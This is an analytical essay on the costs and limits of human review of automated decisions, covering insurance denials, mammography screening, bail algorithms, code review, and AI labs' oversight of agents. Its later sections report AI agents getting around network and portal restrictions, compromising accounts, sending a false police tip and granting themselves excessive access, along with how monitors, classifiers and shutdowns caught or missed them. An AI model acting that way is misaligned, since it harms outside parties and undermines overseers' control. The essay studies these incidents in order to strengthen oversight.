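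A company is also more certain to be penalized for having no reviewer than for having a bad one. Suppose, for illustration, that Uber's software had made a million suspensions. The fine would come to €825 for each. At €100 an hour, a 12-minute review of every case would have cost €20 million, and a ten-second click about €280,000. Either would have defeated the charge that no human took part. The company would have reason to pay the extra €19.7 million only if it expected a court to ask for the records, as the Amsterdam judges did, and to distinguish a review from a click.

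## When less human review does no harm

The best evidence that an organisation can safely cut a human check comes from the MASAI trial in southwest Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the breast screening programme. From April 2021 to December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to a process in which software helped decide which scans needed a second reader. Compared with double reading, the process with software cut the reading workload by 44%, and radiologists found more cancers.

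### One reader or two

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. After each woman's scan, the image archive randomly assigned her to AI-supported or standard reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored the scan from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. On scans scoring 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists saw only after first looking at the scan without the marks. Radiologists needed more than two years' experience to read alone. The final decision to recall a woman for more tests was always made by radiologists.

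The scores showed where a second reader would be useful. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, the 7% who scored 10 had 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. That was one cancer for every 14 scans, compared with one for every 5,000 among the roughly three-quarters of women who scored 7 or less.

The table takes its workload and detection figures from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues' *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), and its later results from Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson's *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal result and before the next screening, or within two years.

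| | AI-supported reading | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

At 50 scans an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues assume, the saving comes to about 970 hours of a radiologist's time.

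Interval cancers are a better test of screening than the number of cancers found, because they include the ones that radiologists missed. A higher number found may include early growths that would never have harmed anyone. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but chance could explain the difference, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the new process narrowly passed.

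### What made the cut safe

MASAI tested AI support together with less second reading, and dropping the second reader without adding AI might well have done harm. Lång and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, which would be about 23 cancers among 53,000 women. The AI support evidently made up for that loss.

A radiologist still read every scan, so a low score never settled a case alone. The researchers also tested the reduced review before recommending it. They could have stopped the trial after 80,000 women if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000, but it was 6.1. And they could measure how many cancers were missed, because a missed cancer is eventually diagnosed. Insurers, by contrast, rarely find out about a wrongful denial, because most patients don't appeal and no registry records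 what happened to them.

The researchers also tried to make use of radiologists' biases by telling them the scores, expecting them to look harder at high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. But they warned that radiologists could come to rely on the software too much over time.

Sixteen radiologists, most of them experienced, read all the scans at one centre, using one type of scanner and one AI system. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* finds that the accuracy of AI systems varies so widely between studies that each screening programme needs to test its own. Denmark's programme also did well with AI, with detection rising from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 scans while the reading workload fell by a third, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. But Denmark compared results before and after the change, so something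 else may have contributed.

A Spanish trial went further and let software clear low-risk scans that no radiologist had read. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) compares this with ordinary double reading of the same 31,301 women's scans. The reading workload fell by 64% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000, but recalls for further tests rose by 15%, too much to meet the trial's own standard.

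### Judges who overrule an algorithm

In MASAI, reviewers and software did well together. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who mostly made the software's decisions worse. In the large mid-Atlantic American city where the judges worked, an algorithm scores each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. Across 37,855 cases, 62 judges overrode 18% of its recommendations, including more than half of the recommendations to detain.

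These overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, such as whether he would have missed a court date. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their cases show how people with such scores behave when free. Angelova and colleagues used those cases to estimate how much misconduct would have occurred if each judge had released the same share of defendants, but lowest-risk first according to the algorithm. Because the share stays the same, a judge doesn't look worse simply for being lenient.

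The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had overridden the algorithm at random.

Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so nobody could have told them apart by override rate. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

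The city couldn't reserve overrides for its best judges because the estimates are too imprecise to show which judges those are. The judges also usually decided from a written report before the hearing, so they had little information that the algorithm lacked. Dana Reyes's reviewer can contribute more than these judges could if she opens the fax.

In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, however, an algorithm alone tended to do worse than judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that judges saw the algorithm's recommendation in a random selection of cases, and that seeing it didn't make their decisions significantly more accurate. The algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges who hadn't seen its advice imposed it in 25%, and the researchers counted unnecessary cash bail as an error. Angelova and colleagues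 removed this kind of difference by holding the release rate constant. An algorithm can therefore rank defendants better than a judge does and still recommend detention too often.

Neither result shows that courts have changed much. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### How to spend 40 hours

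An organisation that can't afford to review everything can choose its cases by uncertainty and stakes:

1. For each case, estimate the chance that the software is wrong and the harm an error would do.
2. Multiply the two and rank the cases by the result.
3. Reserve some of the reviewers' time for a random sample of the cases that nobody would otherwise read.
4. Spend the rest of the time on the cases at the top of the ranking.
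5. Use the errors in the random sample to correct the estimates.

Suppose an insurer's software proposes 1,000 denials a week, of which 50 are wrong, and a nurse has 40 hours to check them. She can read 200 files at 12 minutes each, and she catches 80% of the wrong denials among them. A wrong denial does $2,000 of harm in a routine case and $20,000 in a serious one.

| Proposed denials | Files | Wrong | Harm prevented per careful reading |
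|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, software unsure | 40 | 10 | $4,000 |
| Serious, software confident | 60 | 3 | $800 |
| Routine, software unsure | 200 | 30 | $240 |
| Routine, software confident | 700 | 7 | $16 |

The last group isn't worth reading under the review formula, even if the insurer hires more nurses, because each reading costs $20. The nurse's results depend heavily on how she uses her 40 hours. The first row below uses the same detection curve as the earlier table of review times.

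| Use of the 40 hours | Errors caught | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes on every file | 14 | $92,000 |
| 12 minutes each on 200 random files | 8 | $53,000 |
| 12 minutes each on the 200 files most likely to be wrong | 27 | $198,000 |
| 12 minutes each on the 180 files with the most expected harm, plus 20 random others | 20 | $228,000 |

The last policy catches fewer errors than the third but prevents more harm, because the nurse reads every serious case, even when the software is confident. A manager who counted only corrections would choose the wrong policy.

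The nurse will usually find at most one error in each week's 20 random files, but over 50 weeks the files add up to 1,000, enough to estimate the error rate among unread denials to within about a percentage point, apart from errors the nurse misses. Without this sample, the insurer wouldn't notice if a new fax format caused the software to make errors with high confidence.

The ranking also depends on whose harm the insurer counts. CVS developed a programme that suggested focusing on prior authorization requests with "a significant probability to be denied", according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. This form of selective review chooses cases by how likely they are to be denied rather than how likely a mistake is.

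### Software that learns when to hand over

In the nurse's example, people set the routing rule. A "learning to defer" algorithm learns its own rule from past cases, including how often experts got them right. It hands a new case to the expert if the expert has a higher chance of being right than it does. An uncertain case therefore doesn't always go to a person. The software keeps a case if it has a 60% chance of being right and the nurse has a 55% chance, but hands it over if it has a 90% chance and she has a 97% chance.

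Most such algorithms assume that the expert is equally reliable all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper's algorithm tracks whether an expert's recent decisions were correct and sends her fewer cases when her accuracy drops, though an employer could also give her a break. In tests with simulated experts, the algorithm beat standard methods on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech. In practice, an insurer may not learn for months, if ever, whether its nurse was right.

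*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that weighs the risk of a wrong answer from a language model against the burden of adding to an expert's backlog. As the backlog grows, the algorithm lets the model answer cases on which it is less reliable, so an organisation with too few reviewers lets more errors through.

The system gets feedback on an answer only when an expert reviews it. If a few early successes make it overconfident about one type of case, it stops sending those cases to experts and gets no feedback that could correct the error. They solve this by assuming the lowest accuracy that the evidence so far allows, which sends more cases to experts at the start. This works in their model because the software's accuracy at each level of confidence never changes and the experts are always right. Where accuracy can change, the organisation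 still needs experts to review a random sample of cases permanently.

### Automatic approvals, human denials

Dana Reyes's insurer follows a simpler rule, under which software may approve requests but only a person may deny one. Patients with straightforward requests get a fast answer, and reviewers have more time for the rest. The insurer also has a reason to find wrongful approvals because it pays for them.

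But the Senate staff warned that even if software can only approve, nurses and doctors may face pressure to rubber-stamp its recommendations. For example, a reviewer might treat a request's arrival in her queue as a recommendation to deny it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests fail the insurer's criteria. A reviewer who sees them all should deny one in ten. If software first approves 700 requests that meet the criteria, she should deny one in three of the remaining 300. She has good reason to be more suspicious, but 200 of the patients in her queue still qualify, and she may get used to refusing.

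The staff recommended stronger rules for the committees that oversee insurers' reviews, so that predictive software doesn't unduly influence reviewers. An insurer could also send the reviewer some unmarked requests that the software would have approved. She could then infer less from a request's arrival, and her decisions would provide a check on the automatic approvals, but the patients whose requests were added would wait longer.

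Insurers may not find automatic approvals very attractive. CVS saved far more from denials than from automatic approvals. When it tested its model for maximising approvals, the rate of approvals it called a "Mistake" was ten times higher for post-acute care than for acute hospital admissions.

Approval is also not always the safer decision to automate. The Spanish screening software could clear a woman but not recall her, and a woman whose scan is wrongly cleared can die as a result. Automating only approvals suits insurance because a wrongful denial there harms the patient more than a wrongful approval does and is harder for anyone else to notice.

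### Klarna hires people again

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reduced the number of people in customer service and later partly reversed the cut. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, which it equated to the work of 700 full-time agents. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to profits that year. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna was recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person. He said the company had focused too much on cost, which lowered quality.

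Klarna's agents answered customers rather than reviewing automated decisions, but customers could turn to them when the software failed. Klarna tracked customer ratings as well as cost, and reported in 2024 that customers rated the assistant as highly as its human agents. An average rating can stay high despite poor service in difficult cases if most chats are simple. Klarna didn't publish figures showing how far quality had fallen, and it kept the assistant. Its customers could also use another payment company, an option that people with a refused insurance claim or a benefits debt usually don't have.

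## Human review of AI agents and frontier models

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or filling in web forms, often for hours without further instructions. People can check an agent by approving each action before it happens, reading the finished work, or watching a monitoring system and stopping the agent if something goes wrong. The most detailed data on these checks come from programming, because companies record every change to their code and who reviewed it.

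### Code review after an order to double output

Programmers submit a change to a product's code as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reads before it takes effect. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to complete twice as many pull requests each. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company roughly hit the target in the tenth month, by which time AI had written about 90% of pull requests.

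There were then 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The table converts the study's percentages into counts, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by software | 19 | 260 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
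| Reviewed by nobody | 11 | 99 |

In this table, "nobody" means no human. Reviewers commented on two-thirds more pull requests than before, so they weren't slacking. But the median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a fixed capacity for careful reading and handled the extra load by approving pull requests without reading them carefully. Reviewers can also silently approve good code after reading it carefully, so the number of comments is only a rough measure of careful review.

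Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat, and authors were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage. Like a successful appeal, a reversal happens only after somebody notices a problem. The old reviews may have caught few serious defects, the automated reviews may have made up for the loss, or the defects may not have surfaced yet.

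Comparing pull requests by the same author in the same month, the study found that AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to completion, so reviewers were not approving AI-written code without scrutiny. The total number of pull requests had grown beyond what reviewers could handle.

The company could almost certainly have afforded more human review. It set no limit on AI tool spending, and by April 2026 it was spending $856 a month per developer on one tool, up from $42 the previous July. That is about $19 per pull request, enough to pay for almost 12 minutes of review at the hypothetical nurse's wage. Engineers cost more than nurses, and people who know a particular codebase are hard to hire at any price, but the comparison shows that the company paid much more readily for writing code than for checking it.

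*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for a similar change in the public code of 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Among pull requests with no sign of AI use, the share that another person had formally reviewed held steady at about 80%. The share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Among the most heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Such tools were not yet in use in early 2024, so these people were already getting less review than others before they adopted them.

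*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews, found no support for the claim that AI review solves the problem of having too much code to review. The interviews suggest that developers take up AI review because they already have too much to read. Of the developers surveyed, 79% used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. These developers are in much the same position as Dana Reyes's reviewer with her software-written summary, although they can at least run the code and see what happens.

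### Approving commands one at a time

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove rubber-stamping, just as the 95% agreement in Catalonia's prisons doesn't. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They can judge a plan against their own intentions, which they know better than the software does, whereas a permission request requires them to judge a line of code, perhaps for the hundredth time that day.

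Many users turn off permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with them disabled, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for a broad class of commands. Earlier Anthropic research, summarised in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, found that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Anthropic attributed the difference to growing trust. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes careless approvals to fatigue, which would produce the same clicks as trust.

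Anthropic then ran what was effectively a seeded-error test. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

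The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and worked in a practice environment rather than on their own projects. People guarding their own files might be more careful. Even so, the testers' 5% detection rate late in a session is close to the rate estimated for the invented insurance reviewer who spends ten seconds on a file, and that reviewer could not see all of Reyes's fax, while the testers had the whole dangerous command on the screen.

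### Inside the laboratories

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable ones, also use them as agents in their own research. Anthropic assesses the dangers in periodic reports. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the company's internal checks on agents, including monitoring after they have acted, review of pull requests, and software that blocks some actions. The report found a low risk that misaligned models (those pursuing aims their developers did not intend) would cause a catastrophe.

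Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

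Three people contributed to the review, which they called "relatively lightweight" and based entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers were competent to judge the argument and free to disagree, but like Reyes's reviewer, they were reading a summary written by the party they were checking.

METR later got much more access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already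 have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The amount of work to oversee is also growing. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as last year.

AI laboratories missed some errors for months. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In June an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal, and Australian authorities learned of it only in September.

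Delays like these could mean that reviewers had too many alerts or that no alert reached them. At OpenAI, gaps in monitoring were at least part of the problem. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company acknowledged that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which models used tools. More reviewers would not have helped with the unmonitored runs.

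### Stopping a model, and what it costs

OpenAI published that account in August, after agents had compromised accounts at the AI company Hugging Face and other services. For two weeks it had stopped some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and it was still holding back its largest planned run. It wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays". It also set a rule that, for the most serious alerts, software pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

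On 20 September a research model found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff took another two and a half hours to end the run by hand. Although a person knew about the problem, the model ran for five times as long as the August rule allows for clearing a serious alert.

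OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company has since built, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, or if the system itself fails. Even if this system had been working as designed in September, the run would have lasted about 18 minutes before anyone could have decided to stop it. Agents can do a lot in that time, and OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns outside developers that stopping a request doesn't undo what the agent has already done.

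OpenAI has also added slower checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it treats a full safety case, like those for aircraft or nuclear plants, as an aspiration. Because these decisions are few, experts can spend weeks on each, and most of the expense comes from the delay.

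In September, OpenAI accepted the expense of postponing GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. Its head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The delay is better evidence of real review than any description of the process, because the reviewers changed the outcome.

But a laboratory weighs the cost of a pause against the losses it would itself avoid, as an insurer does with a review. Suppose an alert has a 1% chance of signalling an incident that would do $500 million of damage, and a day's pause to investigate costs the laboratory $1 million. The pause avoids an expected $5 million of harm, so it is worthwhile overall. If the laboratory would bear only a tenth of the damage, the pause saves it an expected $500,000, and it does better by carrying on.

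A company that pauses also risks falling behind rivals that keep working. According to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he might try to coordinate a pause with other laboratories, but agreement could be hard to reach. TechSpot reports that public calls for a slowdown by Altman and Anthropic's chief executive have already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

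### How far the comparison with insurers holds

Volume is growing in both settings, and faster for agents. Medicare Advantage prior authorization requests rose 6% in a year, while pull requests at He and colleagues' company tripled in about the same time. Experts are scarce in both settings. Doctors take years to train, and very few people can judge whether an unusual sequence of actions by a research model is dangerous.

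Errors are also rare in both, and people miss more of what they seldom see. Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones, though the experiment can't separate the effects of rarity from those of fatigue or habit. The losses also often fall on outsiders, such as the Philadelphia police and the Australian government, who had no say in how carefully either company watched its agents.

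The comparison doesn't hold for appeals. A patient who is refused a scan knows it and may complain. HMRC noticed its Child Benefit mistake within weeks because thousands of parents telephoned. But the Philadelphia police were unlikely to call Anthropic about a message in a spam folder, and a programmer who inherits a subtle flaw from an agent may never learn where it came from. A laboratory therefore can't use complaints even as a lower limit on its errors. It would help if agents identified themselves and their owners when acting on other people's websites, so that those affected would know whom to call.

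Reviewers of agents may also understand less than the system they are checking. Reyes's reviewer can read a smudged fax better than the software can, but someone reviewing a long, AI-written program may not be able to find its flaw even with a whole afternoon to look. Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person tended to make results worse where the AI alone was better. This doesn't rule out that a person can help by knowing something the system doesn't. At Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control. She could see that this was more than she had asked for without being a better programmer than Claude.

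A model may also behave differently when it can tell that someone is watching, which no lookup table of billing codes can do.

An agent's worst error can also be far larger than an insurer's. Suppose one agent action in ten million does $100 million of damage. A check that catches 80% of such actions prevents an average of $8 of harm per action checked, as much as the nurse prevents per denial when the software is wrong 0.5% of the time. But to be 95% confident that the rate of disastrous actions is below one in ten million, a laboratory would have to examine about 30 million actions without finding a disastrous one. By then, it would probably have changed the model. Random audits are the best tool for measuring an insurer's errors, but they are nearly useless for measuring agents' worst errors, so a laboratory has to choose what to review mainly by how much damage an action could do.

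AI laboratories can record everything an agent does and replay it, whereas Australia's welfare department had to ask people for payslips from five years earlier. The laboratories also suffer from some of their agents' mistakes. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check blocked it. The hypothetical insurer gains $510 from an uncorrected wrongful denial, but Anthropic would have lost a great deal from that mistake, so it has a commercial reason to pay for detection, though a weaker one when an agent damages somebody else's website.

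### AI reviewers

Anthropic responded to users' careless approvals by replacing them with checks by a second AI system. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans have started in "auto mode", in which this system, a classifier, reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

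The company tested the classifier on the same 1,053 dangerous commands it had shown to people.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier caught 89%, and its performance didn't decline in long sessions. It is also far cheaper than human review. If a programmer on $100 an hour spends 15 seconds on each request, each check costs about 42 cents. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous and she catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones, her checks pay for themselves only if each dangerous command would do about $31,000 of damage. If the classifier costs a tenth of a cent per check, the break-even loss is about $11. These figures are invented, except for the detection rates, but no plausible ones would reverse the ranking.

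An AI reviewer is also easier to improve than human reviewers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples of harmful behaviour, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen it, reducing its miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. An employer who found such a weakness in 1,053 people would have to retrain all of them, and Skitka's experiments suggest that training would only partly work.

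The comparison calls for caution. Anthropic sells the product, and says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. It compared the classifier with people clicking through prompts, which is how most users behave but is a very low standard. It didn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same experiment. Anthropic also found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, but these percentages cover only sessions that its safety software had already flagged, and another AI model graded them.

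Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that automated checks are better than constant requests for approval, but points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

The table also shows that testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of the 116 it missed. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of those misses instead of six. Requiring commands to pass both checks would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Six is a small number, but it suggests that the commands the classifier missed tended to look harmless to people too.

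Two AI reviewers could overlap even more in what they miss. If a reviewer catches 89% of 1,000 dangerous actions, it misses 110. A second, independent reviewer of the same quality would miss about 12 of those, but a copy of the first, looking at the same information, might miss all 110. The agent and its reviewer may also share blind spots if the same company trained both on similar data. In one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, Claude itself reviews the risk assessment, which may catch some errors but can hardly count as an independent opinion. Widespread use of the same classifier makes a shared blind spot worse, because an action that gets past one customer's classifier will get past everyone's.

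AI reviewers can also neglect their work. The reviewer model in Lijo's experiment checked fewer figures when its instructions understated the error rate. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents on software and consulting tasks. The teams could act less safely, largely because responsibility was spread among their members, who checked less and more often ignored a problem or passed it on. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help, much as a second person hadn't helped in Skitka's simulator. Naming one agent as safety lead did help, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification.

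A tired human is still no better than a classifier at reviewing routine commands. The evidence favours having software check everything and people review a few cases chosen for their stakes. OpenAI's monitoring roughly follows this pattern. Simple detectors run continuously on a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more capable and expensive AI investigators, and the most serious alerts go to people. The arrangement depends on the simple detectors, because cases they miss never reach a person.

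### Four safeguards for frontier oversight

**A protected review budget.** The company studied by He and colleagues let pull requests triple and left reviewers to cope. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, reviewers would later have needed to comment on 121 to keep commenting on 39% of the total, almost twice the 65 they managed. The reviewing they did would have allowed the company to increase its output by two-thirds at the old depth of review. Laboratories should make that choice openly, by tying the number of agent actions they allow to the checking they can pay for. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. This is a serious commitment, but in September the company was so short of capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Monitoring and customers use the same capacity, so the monitoring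 budget needs protection from the people who sell subscriptions.

Anthropic's experiment shows that a company can plant a dangerous command in an ordinary workflow and measure the response without risking any damage. Laboratories should test the staff who clear alerts in the same way, at the usual pace and on night shifts. With about 400 planted cases, a measured detection rate of 90% would be accurate to within three percentage points. Each test should continue after someone notices the command, until the model is stopped. OpenAI's alert worked in September but its shutdown failed, and a full drill might have revealed that problem in advance.

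Publishing detection rates would give outsiders something to check. METR could not be confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk, and readers of its later assessment can't see most of the evidence behind it. Companies that fear helping attackers can publish the rate, the number of tests and the general types of error without releasing the cases that got through, as Anthropic has done for auto mode. Companies should report the rate for human reviewers beside the rate for software, along with the number of alerts each person handles and the time it takes to tell outsiders about an incident.

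Employees with the authority to halt a run should be able to use it without asking the people whose deadline depends on the run, and without harming their careers if the alarm proves false. Polish job-centre clerks feared such harm for correcting a profile. OpenAI's 30-minute rule rightly treats doubt as a reason to pause. It would be stronger if the run stopped automatically after 30 minutes and if someone outside the project had to approve a restart.

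It is harder to give outsiders this authority. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the industry, and holds no power over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. METR discloses the social ties. Its reviewers have still published criticism that Anthropic probably didn't welcome, so access has some value even without authority. But METR can only publish its findings, subject to Anthropic's redactions, while a bank supervisor is backed by a regulator with legal powers.
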